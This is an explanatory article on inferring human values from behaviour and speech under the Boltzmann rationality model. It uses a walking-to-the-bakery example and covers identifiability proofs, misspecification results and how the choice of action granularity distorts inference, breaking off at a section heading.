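# Inferring human values from behaviour and speech under Boltzmann rationality

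## How goals are inferred from noisy choices

Value inference means working out what a person wants from evidence such as their actions and speech. Economists do a version of it when they estimate buyers' preferences from their purchases, and most people do it all day without noticing, as when a driver guesses from a pedestrian's glance that the pedestrian means to cross. It matters in artificial intelligence because a system acting on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person values, and people can seldom write one down.

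The usual method assumes that a person tends to choose the better option but sometimes chooses a worse one, and that small mistakes are more common than large ones. An observer then works out which goals would have made the person's behaviour likely. The assumption about mistakes is called Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. The first name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form for the energies of molecules in a gas. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), it is the most popular random-choice model in work of this kind.

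### Why an AI might have to infer values

Some goals are easy to put into numbers. A chess program can get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it can reach superhuman strength by playing against itself using only that score. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and computer science on inferring goals from choices, Rawat and Rust (2026) contrast chess with jobs such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no obvious score. A robot that earned points for each crumb it removed from the table could sweep them all onto the floor. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) take up the argument that even a score a designer has written down is only one more piece of evidence about what the designer wants, alongside demonstrations, corrections and other behaviour.

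A machine that copied people's behaviour instead of inferring their goals would also copy their mistakes, and it would have little to go on when circumstances changed. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir gave a reason to infer goals: an observer who knows what a person wants can work out a new plan when the surroundings change.

The approach is already used at scale. For Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Chatbot developers make the same assumption about human choice when they train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains.

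### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

A man stands at a junction on a long straight street, with a bakery three blocks to his left and a post office three blocks to his right. An assistant on his phone follows his position and has to work out where he is going.

The state is the walker's situation, here the corner where he stands. An action is something he can do there, in this case walk a block left or right. The action space is the set of actions he can choose from in the model. The modeller picks this set, and could just as well describe the same walk as a series of footsteps or as a single choice of errand. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, here from the junction to the bakery door.

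A reward function gives each situation or outcome a number for how much the man wants it. Here, each block he walks carries a penalty of 1 until he arrives. If he wants bread (goal A), the penalties stop at the bakery. If he has a parcel to send (goal B), they stop at the post office. Goals A and B are therefore different reward functions, and the assistant has to choose between them. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used much the same penalties for figures moving through simple mazes, whose goals human viewers had to guess.

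His next move depends on each action's Q-value, the total reward he can expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Under goal A, walking left has a Q-value of −3, one for each block. Walking right has a Q-value of −5, because he would have to walk one block back and then the original three, so left is better by 2. Under goal B the numbers swap, and left is worse by 2. The gap stays the same as he goes along the street, because walking a block in the wrong direction always adds two blocks to his trip, one out and one back.

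These figures assume that he knows where the bakery is. If he is mistaken about its location, he might go right to look for bread, and an observer who assumes he knows the way would conclude that he wants stamps. Baker and colleagues made the same simplification in their models, which gave the agents full knowledge of the maze.

### Reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule

A planner goes from wants to actions. The observer has to go the other way, which psychologists call inverse planning. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), after reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In its probabilistic form it rests on Bayes' rule:

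P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(actions | R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, the upright bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the probability of R after the observer has seen the actions. The prior, P(R), is its probability beforehand. At eight in the morning, for example, the post office is still shut, so the bakery has a much higher prior. The observation model, P(actions | R), is the probability that a person with reward function R would act this way. The observer calculates the product for every candidate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

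As actions accumulate, the prior has less influence on the comparison between reward functions that predict different behaviour. Reward functions that predict the same behaviour keep their prior odds however many actions are observed, a limit that has been proved formally. The observation model, P(actions | R), keeps its influence because the observer uses it to interpret every new action. The observer has to assume this model, since outside a laboratory nobody has a supply of people whose values are already known against whom to check it. A mismatch between the assumed model and the way people really act or speak is called misspecification, and the resulting error carries over into the inferred reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that a model that cannot explain people's behaviour when researchers know the reward cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

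The simplest observation model assumes that people never err, so it fails the first time someone does. Suppose an observer is trying to infer which of two places a man is walking to, one of which is the post office. The man goes a block left to look at a shop window, then turns round and heads for the post office. A walker who never erred would not have taken that route to either place, so the model gives both goals probability zero and the observer can't infer which one he has.

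### The Boltzmann formula

Boltzmann rationality avoids this by giving every action some probability, and better actions more:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s and serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1, so the formula is often shortened to P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)). The probabilities depend only on differences in Q-value. The odds of taking one action rather than another are exp(β × the difference in their Q-values), so a person chooses almost at random between two nearly equal options and rarely picks a much worse one.

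The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. At 0 the choice is random, and at large values it is nearly perfect. Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the observer's degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Its size depends on the units of reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of a person's choices. This leaves out learning, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds a separate assumption that the person's own estimates of the rewards improve over time.

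In the junction example, suppose β is 1 and the assistant initially considers both goals equally likely. A man who wants bread goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, while a man with a parcel goes left with probability 12%. After the man walks one block left, the assistant therefore gives goal A, the bakery, a probability of 88%. Each such step multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4, so a second block raises them to roughly 55 to 1, or 98%. If the assistant had started out 90% sure of the post office, the first block would have raised the bakery's probability to 45% and the second to 86%.

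With β = 0.1, the same first block multiplies the odds by only 1.22, which puts goal A at 55%. Ten such steps would be needed to reach the 88% that one step gave before. The man's behaviour is the same, but the observer now assumes he is more careless. If he really is that careless and the assistant takes β to be 1, the assistant will often be confidently wrong. On his way to the post office, he would set off to the left 45% of the time, and each time the assistant would be 88% sure that he wanted bread.

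### Single steps and whole trajectories

For the two blocks above, the calculation multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps. This is the per-action version, and Ramachandran and Amir built their method on it. The other way is to treat the entire route as one choice:

P(ξ | R) ∝ exp(β × R(ξ))

where ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is the total reward along it, and the alternatives are all the other trajectories the person might have taken. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this version and showed with a small example that it can disagree with the per-action one. Three equally good routes lead from one place to another. One runs by itself the whole way, while the other two share their first stretch and then divide. The whole-trajectory version gives each route a third. In the per-action version the traveller meets two equally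 good roads at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

A route can therefore have a low probability just because it passes more forks, and the best route may not be the most probable one. This happens because the Q-value is calculated as if the traveller will act perfectly after the present, noisy choice, so it doesn't reflect how many good routes remain. The whole-trajectory model can also be written step by step, using a "soft" Q-value that does reflect this number. The shared stretch then becomes twice as likely as the separate road, and each route again has a probability of one third.

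The 2008 formula suits worlds in which each action has a predictable outcome. Rawat and Rust explain that it is biased towards risky choices when outcomes depend on chance. A later version, maximum causal entropy, removes that bias by excluding the world's randomness from the calculation. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume that people behave optimally, follow the per-action Boltzmann formula, or follow this causal-entropy variant.

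It is less clear how much the choice of version matters in practice. Ziebart and colleagues tested both on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, comparing each model's most likely route with the one the driver took. The whole-trajectory model matched 78.8% of the distance, the per-action model 77.3%, and a prediction of the fastest route 72.4%. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved the match more than the choice between the two models did. To save computing time, the whole-trajectory model compared each route only with other reasonably good ones, which was itself an assumption about which routes the drivers considered.

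### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published *Individual Choice Behavior*, which proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. It follows that the probability of choosing an option equals its "strength" divided by the sum of all the options' strengths, which an account of Luce's career in Decision Science News calls the ratio rule. If an option's strength is exp(β Q), the ratio rule becomes the Boltzmann formula. Economists call it the multinomial logit, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats as the same model under another name.

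The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in the 1970s from a different assumption about how people choose, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In their account, people always take the option that is best for them, but the observer can't see part of what they like about each option. If the hidden parts follow a certain bell-like distribution, the choices look random to the observer, with the same probabilities as in the Boltzmann model. The man who walks left with a parcel under his arm has made a mistake if we read his choice as noisy, but in McFadden and Rust's account he had a reason that nobody recorded. Knowing which explanation is right would help an AI serve him.

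Ziebart and colleagues introduced a third justification, the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and under this principle an observer adopts the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what is known. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who does fairly well without being perfect. Suppose a person chooses among three routes, the shortest and two others that are one and two blocks longer, and an observer knows only that the person walks half a block too far on average. The person could be taking the shortest route half the time and the middle one otherwise, or the shortest three times in four and the longest otherwise. But each of these patterns rules out one route altogether, which the evidence doesn't support. The most spread-out pattern with the same average gives the three routes probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%,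 which is exactly the Boltzmann distribution with β at about 0.83. A smaller average loss would give a larger β.

Limited time for thought can also produce Boltzmann choices. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe a chooser who draws options at random and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. If every option is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of choosing each one follows the Boltzmann formula. β measures how picky the chooser is. In their simulation, the length of the search grew roughly in proportion to β, while the gain from searching longer shrank.

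The entropy argument supports using the Boltzmann model when an observer knows only how well a person does on average. It is not evidence that people's errors follow a Boltzmann distribution. Someone who always underestimates how long a walk will take errs in one direction, and an observer using the model will mistake that consistent error for a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accordingly calls for richer models of limited rationality.

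The argument also assumes that the list of options is given. Spreading probability evenly over three routes can give different predictions from spreading it evenly over every footstep the man could take. An observer seldom sees which options a person was choosing among, so it has to rely on a choice set, the options it believes the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong choice set can make the inference worse. It is therefore unclear how far conclusions about a person's values depend on the way the observer describes the person's actions.

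The man at the junction could also say that he is off to buy bread. That would be a stated preference, whereas a preference inferred from his steps is a revealed preference. Researchers have already extended the Boltzmann formula to speech by treating an utterance as another noisy choice. Does adding what people say correct the errors of inference from what they do, and what happens when the observer trusts statements that are wrong?

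## What proofs say about recovering values from behaviour

An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula assumes in advance how people make mistakes. It would be safer to learn both this and what people want from their behaviour, but Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both. Later proofs start from a fixed model of mistakes, such as Boltzmann rationality, and show how far people can depart from it before the inferred values become inaccurate.

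### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong split a person into two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns wants into actions, including foresight, habits, biases and slips. Together they produce a policy π, which lists what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it. This is a little like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them, when they could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

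Suppose the man at the junction always walks left to the bakery. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit:

- He is rational and his reward function is R, which favours the bakery.
- He is anti-rational and his reward function is −R. He dislikes the bakery more than anywhere else, and he always does what is worst by his own standards.
- He has no preferences. His reward function is zero everywhere, and his planner is a fixed instruction to walk left.

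Watching him for longer doesn't help, because the three pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation. The proof already assumes that the observer knows his whole policy and has perfect knowledge of the surroundings. A planner with hard-coded behaviour is also compatible with any reward function, so the fixed instruction would send the man left even if he loved stamps or hated shoes.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a more familiar ambiguity even when people are perfectly rational, because two different reward functions can make the same behaviour best. An observer can reduce that ambiguity by watching the person in many different surroundings. This may fail when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, since the rival planners can fit the behaviour in all of those surroundings.

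A person could lose a lot of reward if an AI cannot narrow down their reward function. Regret measures this loss against the best available policy. Using an earlier result, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever such an AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret any policy could incur.

The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes the argument informally, with an example in which the observer even knows the agent's program. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then it presses another. The same program fits three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. It may always have wanted to press the second button, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button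 it enjoys pressing.

### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The explanation that the man hates bread and always acts against his own preferences sounds contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out. Mindermann and Armstrong checked this with Kolmogorov complexity, a very general measure of simplicity defined as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

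The anti-rational pair differs from the rational one by two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length. No pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because any program that describes a pair can also produce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. The hard-coded pair is just the behaviour plus a short instruction to ignore the reward, so it is nearly as simple as a pair can be. The same is true of a pair in which the man is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else. This pair implies that he never makes a mistake, so if he left his umbrella at home, he wanted to get wet.

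The pair that most of us would call right is probably longer, because it has to record which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment the paper discusses, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person's judgements may change from day to day, so choosing one set of judgements adds more information.

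Under a standard simplicity prior, every extra bit of program length halves a pair's prior probability. If the right pair were 20 bits longer than the hard-coded one, it would start out about a million times less probable. Both pairs predict the same actions, so no observation could change that ratio.

The proof shows that the hard-coded pair has low complexity and that a pair and its negative are almost equally complex, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the right pair is more complex is a conjecture, because nobody can write that pair down and measure its complexity. The proved part is damaging enough, because it means we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants most from what they want least.

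An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula avoids this only by making assumptions. For a single choice, reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, so researchers rule out the reversed version by assuming that β is positive. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because they are beliefs about the planner or the reward function that observation cannot supply. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Learning people's biases from data also requires some assumptions of this kind, which language models trained on human writing might supply.

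### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagines having a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because a real observer has far less to work with, but he considers even this version wide open.

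The table covers speech as well as actions. The approach Christiano examines starts from what a user "says and does", and the AI may ask clarifying questions, so the table would include the user's answer to any question. Suppose a woman buys a pastry every morning but would say, if asked, that she wanted to give them up. She may lack willpower, or she may be saying what she thinks she ought to say. Even with the full table, an observer still has to decide whether the mistake is in what she buys or in what she says.

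Machine-learning researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of the woman would buy the pastry and regret it exactly when she would. Such a model is enough for an AI meant to match a human expert. An AI meant to do better than people has to keep some parts of their behaviour and correct others, and separating the two requires a model of their mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair", and expects that writing one down would be no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

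Asking what the human brain is built to achieve may not avoid the problem. Christiano thinks the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what we are trying to learn about people's values. Mindermann and Armstrong object for the same reason to the idea that biases are efficient solutions to problems our ancestors faced, since it assumes that people's goals are roughly what evolution optimizes for.

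Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. He doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company. His argument is informal and doesn't rule out someone finding a good model of people's mistakes, though predictive accuracy alone would not show that a model was good.

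### How far people can depart from the Boltzmann model

Real people will not follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, so an observer that uses it to model their mistakes will have an inaccurate model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this matters. In their framework, a person with the true reward function R* behaves according to a process g, so the observer sees g(R*). The observer believes that people follow a different process f, and settles on a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) matches g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*. The framework assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the wrong model.

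Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to make the same policies optimal, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

For the weaker standard, they proved that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward function with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action with some positive probability and, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any worse one. Actions that tie for best must be equally likely. The guarantee fails if people can depart from this pattern. The observer must also know what each action leads to and how the person weighs later rewards against earlier ones.

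People's errors therefore don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula. The man at the junction could go the right way 60% of the time however much he stood to lose by going wrong. The observer would misjudge the strength of his preferences but still learn where he wants to go. But if habit took him to the post office on most mornings when he wanted bread, the observer would conclude that he wanted stamps, and watching him on more mornings would only make it more certain.

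Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, which rescales the inferred rewards without changing the ranking of policies. A wrong β did lead to confident mistakes in the earlier junction example, but the assistant there was judging after a single block, and the mistakes would disappear with enough observations. The scale of the rewards would still matter if an AI had to weigh one person's wants against another's.

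Skalse and Abate proved that the model in which people always act optimally is not robust to any misspecification. An observer using it treats every action it sees as one of the best, so an occasional bad habit is enough to corrupt the inferred reward function. The Boltzmann model requires only that the most frequent action be the best one. The causal-entropy model is between the two in robustness.

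### Large errors from small mismatches

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so much depends on whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that misspecification may be manageable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward function, but that otherwise the problem may be practically insurmountable.

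The discount rate, γ, is a good test case. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, and researchers often choose one somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that an observer with the wrong discount rate may not recover exactly the right optimal policies. They presumed that a nearly right rate would at least give similar policies.

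*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the observer's discount rate differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. The distance runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5 they are more or less unrelated, as most pairs of reward functions are. The theorem applies wherever actions make some difference to what happens next, provided the observer has not ruled out any reward functions beforehand. It covers every observation model whose predictions don't change when we add rewards that cancel out at the model's discount rate, including the optimal, Boltzmann and causal-entropy models.

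For example, a woman with a discount rate of 0.99 can walk to work directly or by way of a café. If her reward function also gives her 990 for entering the café and takes away 1,000 when she leaves one step later, she behaves as before, because the later loss counts as 990 when she enters and the two amounts cancel. At a rate of 0.98 the loss counts as only 980, so the café route gains 10. An observer who works with 0.98 can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward function contains these amounts, although at 0.98 they can change which route is best. Larger amounts would make a larger difference, so bringing the two discount rates closer together doesn't solve the problem.

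Mistakes about the consequences of actions have the same effect. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to move the walker straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so with corresponding rewards for the other directions, they predict the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, a step to the right always goes straight, and the best direction under one reward function is the opposite of the best direction under the other.

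A slight change in behaviour can also mislead the observer. With β at 1, a person who prefers left by 0.04 goes left 51% of the time. If the observed figure is 49%, the inferred preference is reversed. This error is not very serious, because the person hardly cares which way they go, but the distance measure counts it as heavily as reversing a strong preference. Skalse and Abate agree that this case is not too worrying by itself, but their proof also shows that excluding reward functions with very small numbers does not restore the guarantee. A reward function can contain large numbers that cancel, as at the café, and still leave the person almost indifferent.

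The 2023 guarantee is compatible with these results. It requires the observer to have the right discount rate and to know what actions lead to, and the café and slippery grid examples each violate one of those conditions. It also requires the best action to be the most likely one, which is no longer true when 51% becomes 49%. A wrong β is harmless in both papers.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the error is likely to be for ordinary people. A guarantee fails if the observer might confuse even one pair of reward functions, however unlikely anyone is to have either of them. For example, few people have a reward function that gives them 990 for entering a café and takes away 1,000 for leaving. An observer that could rule out such reward functions might regain a guarantee, as long as it hadn't ruled out the true one.

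Both papers also assume that people discount exponentially, so that each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep at first and then flatter. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. That person prefers 10 dollars today to 15 tomorrow, because the 15 counts as only 7.5. But the same person prefers 15 dollars in thirty-one days to 10 in thirty, because the values are then about 0.47 and 0.32. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the behaviour of such people generally contains too little information to identify the best policy for them. With exponential discounting, a Boltzmann observer whose model is exactly right does recover the correct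 ranking of policies.

### What identifies a reward exactly

Economists have faced the same ambiguity for decades and have worked out which extra assumptions remove it. Rawat and Rust start with what can be inferred from choice probabilities. If a man goes left 88% of the time and β is 1, then left is better than right by 2. Q-values of −3 and −5 would produce that behaviour, and so would 10 and 8. Choice probabilities therefore leave one number undetermined in every situation, the overall level of the Q-values.

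An anchor action, one whose reward the observer already knows, can supply the missing number. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Lee and colleagues inferred what readers of serialised fiction enjoyed by setting the reward for giving up the story at zero. With an anchor in every situation, an observer can calculate all the other rewards exactly if it also knows the person's discount rate and what the person believes each action will lead to. The observer could instead use a known policy whose average reward is zero in every situation. Watching the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences also determines the rewards, but only up to an added constant.

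Economists usually fill in the beliefs by assuming that people expect what actually tends to happen. A man who is wrong about where the bakery is would violate this assumption. Fixing one action's reward as an anchor is also risky, and Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous". If readers feel guilty about abandoning a story, an observer who sets the reward for quitting at zero will mistake some of the guilt for enjoyment of the story. The observer's model will still fit the readers' behaviour perfectly, but it may fail when circumstances change.

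They give an extreme example of such a failure. An observer can always set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. At the junction, walking left would then earn −0.13 and walking right −2.13, which reproduces the man's behaviour exactly. But if the bakery moved to the other end of the street, this reward function would still make left the more likely choice. The example resembles Mindermann and Armstrong's rational man who gets a reward for whatever he does.

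Researchers can also assume the reward and infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis serves, where it is reasonable to assume that the server wants to win the game. They argued that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve less well than they could. This approach is unavailable for most of life, where nobody can take the reward as known.

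All the conditions in this literature that identify a reward assume that people do the best they can given their beliefs, and that apparent randomness reflects tastes the observer can't see. These conditions remove the ambiguity that remains once the planner is known. According to Rawat and Rust, relatively little work has tried to infer the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

### Whether an adequate answer is enough

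One practical objection is that nobody needs the exact reward function or a guarantee against every strange alternative. An assistant on a phone would only need an answer good enough to act on, and it could use assumptions that any sensible person would accept. Mindermann and Armstrong partly agree. They write that their result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will suffice.

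Some evidence supports this reply. In work that Rawat and Rust cite, Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to people in the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. Self-driving cars with inferred reward functions have handled situations that were not in their training. A reward function that just rewarded people for their usual actions would have failed these tests.

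But these successes are in predicting what people do. A man who loves bread and a man who hates it but always acts against his own preferences would both change direction if the bakery moved. An assistant therefore can't work out from predictions alone whether to help such a man reach the bakery or keep him away from it. It has to assume that people are not anti-rational, as the second man is. Hardly anyone doubts this, so the practical reply succeeds here.

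It is less convincing about the assumption that the best action is also the most likely one. That assumption is plausible for a commuter choosing between familiar roads, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. It is more disputable for a man who says he intends to save for retirement but spends his whole salary every month. An observer who assumes that his usual choice is his best one will conclude that he doesn't want to save, while an observer who thinks he is weak-willed will conclude from the same bank statements that he does. Sensible people hold both views. Reasonable assumptions give an adequate answer where people already agree about what counts as a mistake, but an AI meant to improve on human decisions would often have to work where they disagree.

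Some readers of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* rejected the puzzle. One asked what the values of a retractable pen are, and suggested that the agent with the buttons has no values either. The same reader pointed out that some agents, such as chess programs, work by predicting the results of their actions and choosing the one that scores highest. The reward function is part of such a program's mechanism, and anyone who could read the code could find it. This is a fair limit on the proofs, which assume the observer sees only behaviour. It is less clear whether human brains contain anything so easy to read, and the post's answer is that many of our less examined values are swayed by chance, much as the agent's button-pressing is.

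Another reader proposed a weaker assumption than rationality, namely that people learn. Suppose a toddler chooses between a cupcake and a cricket, tries the cricket first and cries. By the fiftieth time, the toddler reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If later choices tend to be better than earlier ones, the observer can conclude that the toddler prefers cupcakes, without assuming that any particular choice was a good one. The assumption also excludes the anti-rational reading, on which the toddler has learned to choose worse. It suits choices that people repeat often and whose results they notice quickly. It helps little with choices that people rarely repeat, such as choosing a career, and it gives the wrong answer about an addiction that grows stronger with repetition.

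## Why the model fails when actions are described at a low level

The proofs in the previous section assume a given list of the actions a person chooses among, but the same behaviour fits many different lists. A woman who accepts a job by email has made one decision, written four sentences and pressed about 300 keys. An observer that uses Boltzmann rationality can reach different conclusions about what she wants, depending on whether it treats the decision, the sentences or the keystrokes as her actions. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how much these conclusions can differ.

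### Typing slips and life choices

Suppose a keyboard has 50 keys, only one of which is right at any moment, and hitting any of the others costs the typist 1 unit of reward. Under the Boltzmann formula she hits the right key with probability

1 / (1 + 49 exp(−β))

If she is right 99% of the time, β must be about 8.5.

Now suppose she has to choose between two jobs, and the wrong one would leave her worse off by 20 units. With the same β, the odds of her choosing it are exp(−8.5 × 20), or about 1 in 10⁷⁴. People take the wrong job far more often than that. When she does, the observer considers a mistake so unlikely that it becomes practically certain she wanted what that job offered, even if it had given that explanation only one chance in a trillion beforehand.

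The observer could fit β to the large choice instead. If people choose the wrong job 20% of the time, β is about 0.07. But a typist with that β would hit the right key only 2.1% of the time, and pressing keys at random would give 2%. A compromise such as β = 1 fits neither kind of choice. It predicts that she hits the right key 5% of the time and chooses the wrong job once in 485 million tries.

A single β can fit both error rates only if the utility losses change. A typing slip would have to lose her about six times as much utility as taking the wrong job, so an observer that inferred the losses from her errors would conclude that she cares more about avoiding typos than choosing the right job.

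Part of the difficulty is that the β needed to fit the typist's accuracy depends on how many keys the observer lists. If the observer lists just two actions, hitting the right key and missing it, 99% accuracy requires a β of only 4.6, even though the typist is no better or worse than before. Jeon and colleagues derive β from the average loss a person accepts on a given choice set, which helps explain why a β that fits one set need not fit another. The typist loses an average of 0.01 units per keystroke, while a 20% chance of taking the wrong job gives her an average loss of 4 units.

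Some choices are also harder to think through than others. It is easy to see which key has an A on it, but predicting whether a job will still be bearable in five years takes a lot of thought. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) points out that the Boltzmann probability of an action depends on its true value, not on how much effort it takes to work that value out.

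An obvious remedy is to let β vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposes a β that depends on the person's situation, though its planned test of goal inference in a grid world still lacked human data. Letting β vary also makes values harder to infer, because a choice probability depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. If β is unrestricted, a 20% error rate could come from a careful woman who hardly minds which job she gets or from a careless one to whom it matters a great deal. To separate the two, the observer would need to learn β for each kind of decision from cases where it already knew what people wanted.

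### Shorter time steps

In the junction example, walking a block in the wrong direction left the walker 2 units worse off, and with β at 1 he went the right way 88% of the time. But the choice of a block as the unit of action is arbitrary. If a phone records his position every tenth of a block, each of those stretches could count as an action instead. A wrong one leaves him 0.2 units worse off, so with the same β the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, that he goes the right way.

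This makes no difference to an assistant inferring whether someone is heading to the bakery or the post office. Each short stretch to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the bakery by exp(0.2), so ten of them multiply the odds by exp(2), just as one whole block did. The results agree because the goals are mirror images. For either goal, the model predicts a 55% chance of moving towards it and a 45% chance of moving away, so the sums that make the probabilities add up to 1 are identical and cancel.

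They don't cancel for other pairs of goals. Suppose the alternative is that the man is out for a stroll and equally likely to go either way. If he walks one block to the left, that favours the bakery over the stroll by 1.8 to 1 if the observer counts blocks, and by 2.6 to 1 if the observer counts tenths of a block.

The forecasts change much more. Suppose a block takes a minute to walk. With whole blocks as actions, the model predicts that a man who wants bread will take about four minutes, on average, to reach the bakery three blocks away. With tenths of a block as actions, it predicts half an hour, because he keeps turning round. The probability that he walks the first block without turning back falls from 88% to about 0.25%. With still shorter steps, the model predicts that he will walk back and forth near the junction for hours.

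The inferred strength of his desire changes too. Suppose he makes one decision at each corner, gets it right 88% of the time and never turns round in the middle of a block. An observer that treats each block as one action correctly infers a penalty of 1 per block. An observer that treats each tenth of a block as an action also sees him going the right way 88% of the time, because he walks all ten tenths of a block in the same direction. It infers a penalty of 1 per tenth, or 10 per block, so it overestimates how much he minds walking by a factor of ten.

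Multiplying β by ten would make the forecast of his speed right again. But then a single block would multiply the odds in favour of the bakery by exp(20), about 485 million, when his one decision justifies a factor of only 7.4. No value of β gets both the forecast and the evidence right, because the formula treats the ten tenths as ten separate decisions.

The version with "soft" Q-values, which reflect how many good routes remain, has a different problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, notes that this version needs the total weight of all possible routes to be finite, so going round in circles must not be too attractive. On the long street, each additional step roughly doubles the number of possible routes. If a step is a whole block and β is 1, each step also multiplies a route's weight by exp(−1), or 0.37, which more than offsets the doubling.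 If a step is a tenth of a block, the factor is exp(−0.1), or 0.90, and the total weight grows without limit. The model then makes no prediction, although the man, the street and the cost of walking a block are the same.

### Near-duplicate routes

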